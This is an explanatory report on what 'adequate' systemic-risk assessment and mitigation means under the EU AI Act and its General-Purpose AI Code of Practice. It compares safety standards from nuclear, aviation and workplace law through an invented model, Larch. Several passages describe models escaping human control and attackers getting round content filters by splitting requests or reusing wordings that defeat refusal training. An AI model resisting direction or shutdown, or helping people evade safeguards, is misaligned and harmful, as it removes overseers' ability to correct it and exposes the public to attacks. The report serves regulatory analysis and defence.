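# Defining adequate risk assessment and mitigation for general-purpose AI models in a regulatory code

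## What does EU law require, and what has to be adequate?

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, but a short chapter covers the models that companies build these products on. Article 55 requires the companies behind the most capable models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, which are, roughly, harms large enough to matter across the whole EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce that duty with fines since 2 August 2026. The Act does not state how much assessment or mitigation is enough.

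The gap exists partly because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before chatbots became popular, and legislators added the rules on models late in the negotiations. *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, published on the law site MediaLaws, describes the result as a "bare minimum" compromise that leaves much of the substance to Commission guidance, soft law and the courts.

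The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which the EU AI Act defines as models with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents are familiar examples. A model used only for research or prototyping falls outside the definition until it reaches the market. The company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is its provider.

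### Risk, mitigation and what is left over

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. The most obvious method, multiplication, would rate a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths, because both give ten expected deaths. Many people would want a regulator to be stricter about the larger disaster.

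Risk assessment means working out which harms a model could cause and how probable and severe each one is. Mitigation is whatever the provider then does to reduce that probability or severity, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, restricting who may use it, or protecting its files from theft. The risk that remains after mitigation is called residual risk.

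Suppose a provider estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will use its model to cause a regional blackout within a year, and believes that its safeguards reduce this to 1 in 10,000. Real estimates are rarely this precise, but in this example the provider has assessed the risk and mitigated it. More measurement could make the estimate more reliable, but it could not determine whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough, because that depends on how much risk people should have to bear.

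The EU AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than risk in general. The risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", as when thousands of companies build on one model and all inherit the same flaw. The European Commission explains high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a capability that counted as high-impact when the Act passed may no longer count a few years later.

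Because the category changes over time, the Act uses computing power as a practical marker. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). This figure is convenient because developers can estimate it before anyone tests the model, but it measures only the computation used in training, not what the model can do to people. The threshold helps determine which providers have the extra duties, but not how well they must perform them.

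### Four duties, and one "adequate"

Article 55(1) gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- (a) to perform model evaluation, meaning tests of the model, with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
- (b) to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether the risks stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
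- (c) to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities;
- (d) to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Only point (d) uses the word "adequate", and it does not specify which attackers the protection must stop. Protection that would stop a lone thief may be useless against a foreign intelligence service. Still, point (d) at least requires providers to reach some level. Point (a) refers to the state of the art and point (c) to delay, but point (b) has no such qualifier.

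Taken literally, "assess and mitigate" does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. A provider that lowered a grave risk by one per cent would have mitigated it. But if providers were in breach whenever any risk remained, no capable model could stay on the market. Neither reading is workable, so somebody has to set a level in between.

Article 56 of the EU AI Act, on codes of practice, comes closest to setting a standard of adequacy. Under it, a code should cover measures for assessing and managing systemic risks that are "proportionate to the risks" and take account of "their severity and probability". This rules out treating a trivial risk and a catastrophic one alike, but does not specify how much assessment and mitigation is enough. The article instructs the public bodies that oversee the code, so it affects providers only through the code's contents. In July 2025, a post on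 the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2025) described "considerable vagueness" in the obligations for general-purpose AI models and expressed hope that the code would clear it up.

### The code of practice

A code of practice under the Act is a voluntary document that describes how a provider can meet its legal duties. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on one to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one receives a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a code brings no such presumption. In their briefing for the European Parliament, *The European Union's AI code of practice*, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) expected harmonised standards for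 these models only "in a few years". A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, another phrase that the Act leaves undefined.

This report examines the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). According to the European Commission, the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. More than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rights-holders' groups and national governments took part. The experts held three rounds of consultation and reviewed over 1,600 written submissions and the feedback from 40 workshops. They divided the work among four groups, one for transparency and copyright and three for systemic risk. The systemic risk groups covered risk identification and assessment, technical mitigation, and governance, respectively.

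Digital Policy Alert's database entry *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists three drafts of the code, published on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The drafters missed that deadline, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July with the press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

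Marcelin and Apraxine point out that the drafters were turning a law from the Commission's previous term into detailed guidance while the new Commission was promising to simplify rules and several European industries wanted the whole Act paused. The first three drafts did not satisfy the parties, and reactions to the final one were mixed. Some providers and other large technology companies complained that its measures went beyond the Act. Civil society groups saw improvements but were still dissatisfied.

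The European Commission maintains that the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. This is formally correct, because signing is voluntary. But Article 55(1)(b) does not specify what level of risk assessment and mitigation is required, so comparing the Code with it cannot settle the dispute over scope. Any document that does specify a level will look like an extension of the law to those who wanted a lower one, and like a loophole to those who wanted a higher one.

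The finished Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which deals with Article 55, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers that have signed the Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

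### What the official assessment tested

Before anyone could rely on the Code, it had to be assessed by the AI Office and the AI Board, in which each member state has a representative. Under Article 56(6) of the EU AI Act, they must check whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish "their assessment of the adequacy" of that code. Article 53 contains the lighter duties, on documentation and copyright, that apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Adequacy in this sense means that the Code addresses each duty in the two articles.

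The Commission and the Board announced on 1 August 2025 that the Code is, in the European Commission's words, "an adequate voluntary tool" for providers to demonstrate compliance. The Commission also published a formal opinion. Its main finding, according to CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, is that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission matched the Code's commitments on serious incidents to Article 55(1)(c), for example, and those on cybersecurity to Article 55(1)(d).

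The Act tells the AI Office and the Board to aim for codes that contain key performance indicators (measurable signs of whether a commitment is achieving its purpose) "as appropriate". The Code has no formal indicators. According to the CADE Project, the Commission noted this in its opinion and judged the reporting commitments adequate for now. That is a defensible reading of "as appropriate", particularly while the science of testing models is young. However, the Code received official approval without any set of figures against which an outsider could check a provider's results.

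Both assessors already knew the Code, since the AI Office had organised the drafting and member states had followed it through the Board. They were also under time pressure, because the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, the day after the announcement. From that date the Commission could have issued common rules if the Code had been unfinished or inadequate, but it had none ready. None of this makes the finding wrong, and any reader can check the Code's coverage by comparing it with the statute. But the statute doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. The assessors could confirm that the Code has a procedure for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, but they had no legal standard for judging whether following it leaves little enough risk, and they did not examine any model.

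The finding is also provisional. The AI Office and the Board must keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its objectives, and the Commission can revisit its opinion. Separate approval through an implementing act would go further and give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU. National experts can block this approval by a qualified majority.

### Four things that can pass or fail

"Adequate" can therefore describe four things: the Code as a whole; the provider's Framework, which is its standing document on how it assesses, accepts and mitigates systemic risks; the assessment of a particular model; and the set of mitigations on that model, which is judged by the residual risk it leaves. Because the same word is used for all four, it is easy to assume that if one is adequate, the others are too.

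Larch is an invented model whose provider has signed the Code. It is very good at finding flaws in software, including the software that controls power stations, so the provider has to deal with the risk that somebody uses it to cause a blackout.

The Code passed in August 2025. The provider's Framework treats this risk as acceptable unless a model can carry out a whole attack on a power grid without human help. Larch cannot do that, but it can make three skilled attackers as productive as thirty, which the Framework does not take into account. The Framework may have every heading the Code calls for and still set the wrong threshold for acceptable risk. The Code allows for such failures by requiring each signatory to review the adequacy of its own Framework at least once a year.

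Suppose the provider corrects the Framework so that it counts help to human attackers, but its testers run Larch without the programming tools that customers will have. Larch does badly, and the provider records a low risk. The assessment of Larch is unsound even though the Framework is now sound.

The testers try again with the tools switched on and correctly find that Larch is dangerous. The provider adds a filter that blocks requests about power stations, but attackers get around it within a week by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces. The assessment was good, but the mitigations were poor. Larch still does not meet the acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the provider treats a risk as acceptable. Verfassungsblog explains that under the Code, a provider that finds a risk unacceptable has to mitigate it until the model meets those criteria.

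A provider's risk assessment can also be inadequate when the residual risk is low. If the provider had never tested Larch properly but had supplied it only to a dozen grid operators, on closely monitored machines, the residual risk might be tiny. But the provider would have no good grounds for believing so, and it would still have breached its duty to evaluate the model.

Even the Code could have been inadequate on its own. If the drafters had left out serious incidents, the text would not have covered Article 55(1)(c), and the AI Office and the Board would have had to find it inadequate. The omission would not have changed how safe Larch was on its dozen machines.

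## What kinds of standard could define "adequate"?

Lawmakers in older safety fields have often required safety without specifying how much, as the EU did in Article 55. Courts, engineers and regulators then had to supply a test, and they have arrived at five main kinds. A precaution can be adequate because it matches common practice in the field, because the remaining risk is below a stated number, because any further precaution would cost far too much, because qualified experts judge it sufficient, or because the company's argument for it has convinced a reviewer.

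### Accepted practice or the state of the art

Under a standard of conformity, a provider has done enough if it does what competent people in its field do, or what the best of them do. These two levels of practice can differ greatly. German law has a separate formula for each and a third, stricter one, and the country's highest court compared all three in a case about a nuclear power station at Kalkar.

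The station was to house a fast breeder, a type of reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The authorities issued the first partial construction permit in December 1972, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought that parliament should have written more concrete criteria for so dangerous a machine. In the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the judges disagreed. They described three ways of tying a law to technical progress:

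- "Generally recognized technical rules". An authority only has to find out what most practising technicians think. That is fairly easy, but the rules lag behind new technology.
- The "state of the art". A precaution can count before it has general recognition or a long record in practice. The standard keeps up better, but authorities and courts find it harder to establish the facts.
- Existing scientific knowledge and technology, the formula in the Atomic Energy Act. This goes a step further. The full German judgment adds that if science calls for a precaution that nobody can build yet, the authority must refuse the licence.

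The court upheld the strictest formula, although it was vague. It held that rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety" because they would stay fixed while knowledge advanced. It also accepted some residual risk, so an authority may license a reactor without absolute certainty that it will cause no future damage. But the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the worse the potential harm, the lower it must be. The judges acknowledged that this flexibility leaves authorities and courts with the burden of working out what the formula requires.

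Evidence of conformity is easy to gather because an inspector needs only technical standards, research papers and knowledge of what other companies do, and doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its staff that probably most of its judgements come down to comparing a company's practice with relevant good practice. It also tells them that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good.

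That warning matters more for AI than for mining or construction. AI risk assessment is only a few years old, and many of the technicians whose majority opinion would count work for a handful of providers. If all of those providers skip the same test, skipping it is accepted practice. A state-of-the-art standard can also be too strict. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the regulator's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, gives the example of furniture makers, who under such a standard would have to install the technology that keeps medicine factories clinically clean.

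### A numerical limit on harm

A numerical standard is met when the estimated probability or amount of harm stays below a stated figure. The best-known figure comes from aviation, where each type of failure that would bring down a large aircraft is limited to about one in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour).

The European advisory text *AMJ25.1309* explains how the limit for each failure was derived. Aeroplane systems had caused about 10 per cent of serious accidents. On the basis that new designs should do no worse, the text allows one serious accident per ten million flight hours (10^-7) from all system failures together. Checking a design against that total would require analysing every system on the aircraft together, so the text "arbitrarily" assumes that an aircraft has about 100 potential failures that could cause such an accident. Dividing the total by 100 gives 10^-9 for each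 one, as the International Federation of Airworthiness sets out.

The one-in-a-billion figure is based partly on accident records and partly on rounding, and was chosen so that engineers could work on one system at a time. They can't test for it directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two pumps each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and fail independently, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. This approach is still in use. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, standardised the criteria for such assessments, including those for flight controls and engines.

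British regulators have annual limits on the risk of death. HSE published the first version of its document on tolerable risk in February 1988, after an official report on nuclear power recommended that the public should have an account of the risks. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives these figures for industry generally:

| Risk | Guideline per year |
|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker: upper limit | 1 in 1,000 |
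| Death of a member of the public who bears the risk for society's benefit: upper limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of any individual: "broadly acceptable" below this | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more: upper limit | 1 in 5,000 |

The figure for 50 deaths comes from the chemical and fuel plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE turned that judgement into a general criterion, but warns that it may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The risk of an attack aided by an AI model differs from that of a chemical plant at least as much as the risk of a stadium crush does, so the criterion may not be valid for it either.

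The limits on individual risk would suit systemic risk even less. If a model exposed each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, each person's risk would be just within the limit for the public, but about 45,000 people would die annually.

In HSE's experience the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. An average can also hide a problem. The yearly risk of dying from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million across the whole population, below even the level for broadly acceptable risks. But some of the incidents happened because landlords skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants exposed, so the regulator took enforcement action. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley,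 Nicholls and colleagues, is harsher about how industry uses such numbers.

Applying a limit of this kind requires a defensible estimate to compare with it. If the estimate is a guess, the verdict is also a guess, although it will look like a measurement.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law has a test that doesn't need a fixed level. A company must take every available precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a section of underground roadway collapsed and killed Mr Edwards as he walked along it. His widow sued, and the Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much.

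The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roads in their mines secure. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) summarises the ruling, an owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not "reasonably practicable". This meant weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The owner was excused only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

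The word "gross" makes this stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a guard rail costs £30,000 and prevents injuries worth £20,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but a ratio of 1.5 to 1 is hardly a gross disproportion, so the company would probably have to install it. HSE has no formula for the ratio at which a cost becomes gross. It believes that the ratio should rise with the risk, and admits that no authoritative case law settles the point. But HSE doesn't let a company plead that it can't afford a precaution, or choose a significantly cheaper option that protects people less.

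The legal authority for this is weaker than its influence suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, under which HSE now enforces the test.

To apply the test, a regulator needs a list of possible precautions, with the cost of each and the amount of risk it would remove. The company usually knows these things best, but it has an interest in listing few precautions and reporting high costs. An extremely dangerous product can also pass the test if no affordable precaution would make it safer, because its risk is already as low as reasonably practicable.

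HSE closes this gap by combining standards. Risks above the upper limits are unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. Between those limits and the broadly acceptable level, companies must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. HSE expects good practice as a minimum, whatever the risk estimate. It combined the standards because it had found problems with using each alone: limits can force decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, cost-benefit comparisons set no upper limit on risk, and technology standards often ignore cost.

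One detail of the British guidance could cause trouble if a regulator copied it for AI. HSE says it can't reject a design outright if the "very essence" of the business depends on it, and can only require the company to reduce the design's risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but a provider of general-purpose models could reasonably argue that general ability is the essence of its business and that removing the dangerous part would leave a different product.

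### Expert judgement under an open term

The US Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" but sets no numerical level of protection. This standard is met when the NRC, applying its expertise, finds that protection is adequate.

The courts had to decide whether the NRC could consider cost. Reactors run for decades, so the NRC sometimes orders an existing plant to add a new safety feature, which the industry calls backfitting. Its first backfitting rule, from 1970, drew opposite complaints. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the rule had not made the NRC review older plants systematically, while the chairman of an NRC task force wrote that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe. In 1985 the NRC adopted a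 new rule under which the benefits of a backfit generally had to justify its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the new rule in court.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit struck down an NRC rule and described two tiers of protection. The first is adequate protection, which does not mean zero risk. The NRC must set and enforce this level without considering cost, regardless of plant owners' "pleas of poverty." The second is any safety beyond that level, for which the NRC may weigh costs against benefits as strictly as it chooses.

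The majority also relied on an older decision in which the regulator said that a nuclear plant is "no safer because it is needed". The same point applies to AI. If a model helps develop medicines, that may be a reason to accept the risk of an attack on the power grid, but it does not make the attack less likely.

The ruling's weight is open to some doubt. Judge Williams agreed with the result but called the majority's discussion of adequate protection an "extended dictum", meaning remarks the court didn't need to decide the case, because both sides already agreed on the point. The doubt hardly matters in practice, since the NRC wrote the exclusion of costs into a revised rule in 1988. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing that the rule needed "objective criteria" to separate what adequate protection requires from what goes beyond it. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S.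 Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule without such criteria. American law therefore clearly excludes some considerations from the judgement but leaves the NRC to decide where the line falls.

Such a standard can draw on any relevant evidence, including evidence that nobody foresaw when the law passed. It needs experts who understand the technology, can demand information and don't depend on the companies they judge. It fails when outsiders can't predict or check the result. Its practical requirements can also change without any amendment to the statute.

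A current example is the rule that US nuclear sites must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal dose limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026 to abolish this rule, and *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that it was still preparing the change in late August. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* (2026), the NRC says the new rules would still provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the dose limits would stay and that a "graded approach", with stricter measures as doses near the limits, would replace the current rule. The NRC's chairman said the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. If the NRC is right, protection can be "adequate"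 with or without a duty to minimise exposure below the limits, and people living near a plant can't tell from the phrase whether that duty applies.

An open term works differently when no expert body defines it. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" in the AI Act is such a term, and that the Act leaves key decisions about its meaning to the providers. In American nuclear law, by contrast, the plant owner does not decide what counts as adequate. The EU's law on large online platforms also uses the term "systemic risk" and doesn't define it at all.

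### A safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The provider passes if the argument satisfies a competent reviewer. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, had recommended that operators be required to show why each installation was safe.

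Safety cases only work if the reviewer has power over the company. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can reject a safety case, ask the company to consider a different design, or stop further work. It also demands more rigorous arguments where the initial risk is greater. A safety case can show that a product meets some level of safety, but somebody still has to choose that level. HSE's test is whether the design reduces risk as low as reasonably practicable.

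A safety case for Larch, the invented model that is very good at finding flaws in power-station software, would have four parts. The claim might be that Larch does not raise the yearly chance of a blackout by more than a stated amount. The evidence could include trials in which skilled testers attack a copy of a power station's network, some with Larch and some without. The provider would also have to list its assumptions: that the testers are as good as real attackers, that nobody steals the model's files, and that customers use the same version as the testers. Finally, the provider would say how confident it is in each step. Overall confidence falls quickly as an argument gets longer. If the claim depends on three independent assumptions, each 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only about 73 per cent.

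Researchers have begun to adapt the method to the most capable AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops the first argument for cyberattacks. A developer describes how an attack could happen, identifies the tasks an attacker would need the model for, and tests whether the model can do them. Larch can do them, so its provider would have to base its argument on safeguards, which is harder.

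Safety cases fail when the author sets out to confirm what everybody already believes. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed dangers that a careful analysis would have found.

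### One model under all five standards

Suppose Larch's provider has replaced the filter that attackers got around within a week. Its own testers have spent 200 hours trying to get past the new filter without success. Most rival providers use similar filters. One rival also checks the identity of every customer who wants help with industrial software, which Larch's provider does not do.

The provider's experts gave a middle estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance per year that Larch helps somebody cause a blackout that kills 50 or more people. Individual estimates ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100,000. The blackout would cause €20 billion in total damage, including a monetary value for the deaths. Identity checks would cost €1 million a year and halve the risk.

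Larch meets the standard of accepted practice because its safeguards are the usual ones, but it fails the state-of-the-art standard because a rival has shown that identity checks are possible. The strictest Kalkar formula could require still more if researchers have shown that some further precaution is necessary.

Whether the risk meets a numerical limit depends on whose estimate the regulator uses. If a regulator applied the British limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, despite the warning against doing so, the middle estimate would be a quarter of the limit and the most pessimistic would be ten times the limit.

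For reasonable practicability, the calculation starts with an expected loss of €1 million a year (€20 billion divided by 20,000). Identity checks would save half of that, €500,000, at a cost of €1 million. A ratio of two to one is probably not gross, so Larch fails until its provider introduces the checks. On the most optimistic estimate, the ratio would be ten to one, and the provider could fairly argue that this is gross. On the most pessimistic estimate, the checks would save twenty times what they cost. But if that estimate is right and no other affordable precaution exists, Larch would pass once it had the checks, with a remaining risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, five times the British limit.

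The result of expert judgement could depend on which experts are asked. Grid engineers who know how slowly power companies repair their software might find the safeguards inadequate, while security specialists impressed by the filter might find them adequate. Under the American rule, neither group could consider the €1 million.

A reviewer of Larch's safety case would probably send it back, because the testers work for the company that built the filter and their 200 hours of testing is weak evidence of what determined outsiders could do in a year. The provider could then hire outside attackers. If they failed too, the case might pass without any change to Larch.

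### What carries over to AI

The aviation limit started from a long record of accidents, and British regulators could compare their limits with published death rates. Nobody has a comparable record of blackouts or epidemics caused with the help of AI models, and a few years without one are little evidence that the risk is low. A provider would need about 15,000 years without an event to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that its yearly risk is below 1 in 5,000. The lack of a record is a problem for numerical limits. It is also a problem for reasonable practicability, because weighing the benefit of a precaution requires some idea of the risk it removes.

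Defenders of numerical limits can reply that HSE calls its figures guidelines for use with common sense. HSE also says the accident-frequency curves behind its limit for 50 deaths have drawbacks but have proved helpful "in the absence of much else". Defenders can add that a provider that releases Larch accepts some probability of a blackout whether or not it writes the number down, and writing it down at least lets other people dispute it.

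I think the rules on workplace chemicals offer the best answer. Regulators often can't say how likely a given exposure is to cause disease, so they limit the exposure itself. For substances with a safe threshold, they look for the highest dose at which nobody has observed harm and divide it by a factor for uncertainty. HSE notes that these limits are not expressed as probabilities of harm. A regulator of AI could similarly limit uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. Testers can measure uplift, but the limit would only be as good as uplift in a test is at predicting harm in the world.

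Attackers are a harder problem than physical hazards because they look for the weakest safeguard. Aircraft engineers can multiply the failure rates of two pumps because a fault in one usually has nothing to do with the other. But an attacker who finds a wording that defeats Larch's refusal training will try it on the filter too, and may post it online for thousands of others. Multiplying the failure rates of the training and the filter would then make Larch look far safer than it is. Attackers also weaken a conformity standard, because a published list of accepted safeguards tells them what to prepare for.

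AI models change faster than products in other fields. A provider can retrain a model every few weeks, and customers connect it to new tools, so the version people use may differ from the one that passed. HSE accepts that an old plant may carry more risk than a new one, partly because adding a safety feature later costs more than designing it in. That reasoning only partly applies to AI. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter for all customers at once, so it has little excuse for leaving the old version unchanged. But it can't add anything to copies people have already downloaded, so for those it has to get the judgement right before release.

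Defenders of safety cases reply that their method handles change better than the others, because a written case lists the assumptions that have to stay true. If Larch gets a new tool, customers are no longer using the tested version, and the reviewer knows which part of the argument relied on that assumption and has to be reopened. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators monitor safety cases continuously and withdraw approval quickly when new evidence appears. To address the Nimrod problem, they propose a "risk case", in which a separate team argues that the model is too dangerous to release. That team would need the same access to the model as the people who wrote the safety case, and enough time to use it.

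## How does the EU code define good enough work?

The Code relies mainly on the first of these older standards, conformity. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to work in ways that are "appropriate" or "state of the art", and its glossary defines both terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, has ten recitals on general principles, ten commitments divided into numbered measures, the glossary, and four appendices with more detailed rules.

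### What the glossary defines

"Best practice", the lowest level, covers the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available at a given time. "State of the art" is higher, at the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". A method that every provider uses may therefore fall short of the state of the art, which may include a method that a university laboratory has published but no provider has adopted.

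The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic risk duties, so a very small group of competitors determines best practice. Setting the state of the art above best practice prevents them, at least on paper, from keeping the standard low by all skipping the same test.

In the Kalkar judgment's terms, the Code's best practice resembles generally recognised technical rules. Its state of the art could match either of the two stricter formulas. The word "research" points to the strictest, which can require precautions that nobody can build yet. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, argue for a standard closer to the middle formula. They would count a measure only if it is technically feasible, balances effectiveness against burden, and is open to independent scrutiny. They also note that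 neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to settle competing claims about which methods qualify.

"Appropriate" is the most common term and the most flexible. It means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. The definition sets no fixed level, so whether a test is appropriate depends on whether it achieves that purpose, not on how advanced it is. Recital 1 limits this flexibility by saying that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule the risk out. For example, the provider of a model that can barely write a working program could rule out serious cyberattacks with a simple test, but Larch's provider could not.

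Readers already disagree about these terms. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) says "state-of-the-art" includes current best practices, which loses the glossary's distinction between the two. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reads the commitment to a state-of-the-art Framework as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. METR's reading fits the text better. It also means the standard keeps changing, because a leading method becomes best practice once every provider accepts it, and signatories then have to look beyond it.

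The chapter uses "adequate" throughout, but its glossary does not define the word. Signatories must have an adequate level of cybersecurity, an adequate number of outside evaluators, and adequate computing budgets and staffing for their tests. Measure 1.3, on reviewing the Framework, comes closest to defining it, describing "Framework adequacy" as whether the Framework's processes and measures are appropriate for the systemic risks of the provider's models.

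In the code, "adequate" means "appropriate", and "appropriate" means fit for a purpose. Under Commitment 5, the purpose of safety mitigations is to ensure that the risks are acceptable. The provider writes the criteria for acceptable risk under Commitment 4, so whether its mitigations are adequate depends on criteria it chose itself.

### From identifying risks to accepting them

Before a model goes on the market, its provider must complete a full cycle: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, mitigate them and start again. The level of effort varies from step to step:

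| Step | Level of effort named | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | A "structured process" and four compulsory risks | Which other risks are systemic |
| Build scenarios | "Appropriate" | How many, and in what detail |
| Gather background information | "Appropriate" breadth and depth | Which sources to use |
| Test the model | "At least state-of-the-art" | Which tests reach that level |
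| Work out how harm could occur | "At least state-of-the-art" | Which method to use |
| Estimate probability and severity | "At least state-of-the-art" methods, "adequate" format | Numbers or words |
| Decide on acceptance | "Appropriate" criteria and safety margin | How much risk is acceptable |
| Add safety mitigations | "Appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" | Which safeguards, and how robust |
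| Protect the model from theft | "Adequate", with listed measures | Which attackers to stop beyond a minimum |

The provider starts with a list of possible risks in the areas that the Act names, from public health to fundamental rights, and keeps those that meet the definition of systemic risk. It also considers features such as how quickly the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Four specified risks are always on the list:

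- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

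For weapons and cyberattacks, the chapter includes models that "significantly" lower the barriers for attackers, but it gives no numerical threshold. Larch, which makes three skilled attackers as productive as thirty, would surely qualify, but a model that made them as productive as four would be harder to classify.

The provider has more discretion over risks outside these four. For example, it must consider discrimination but can leave it out if it concludes that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) questions this limit because many kinds of model can cause large-scale discrimination and manipulation. This objection applies to the Act's definition, which the drafters of the Code could not change.

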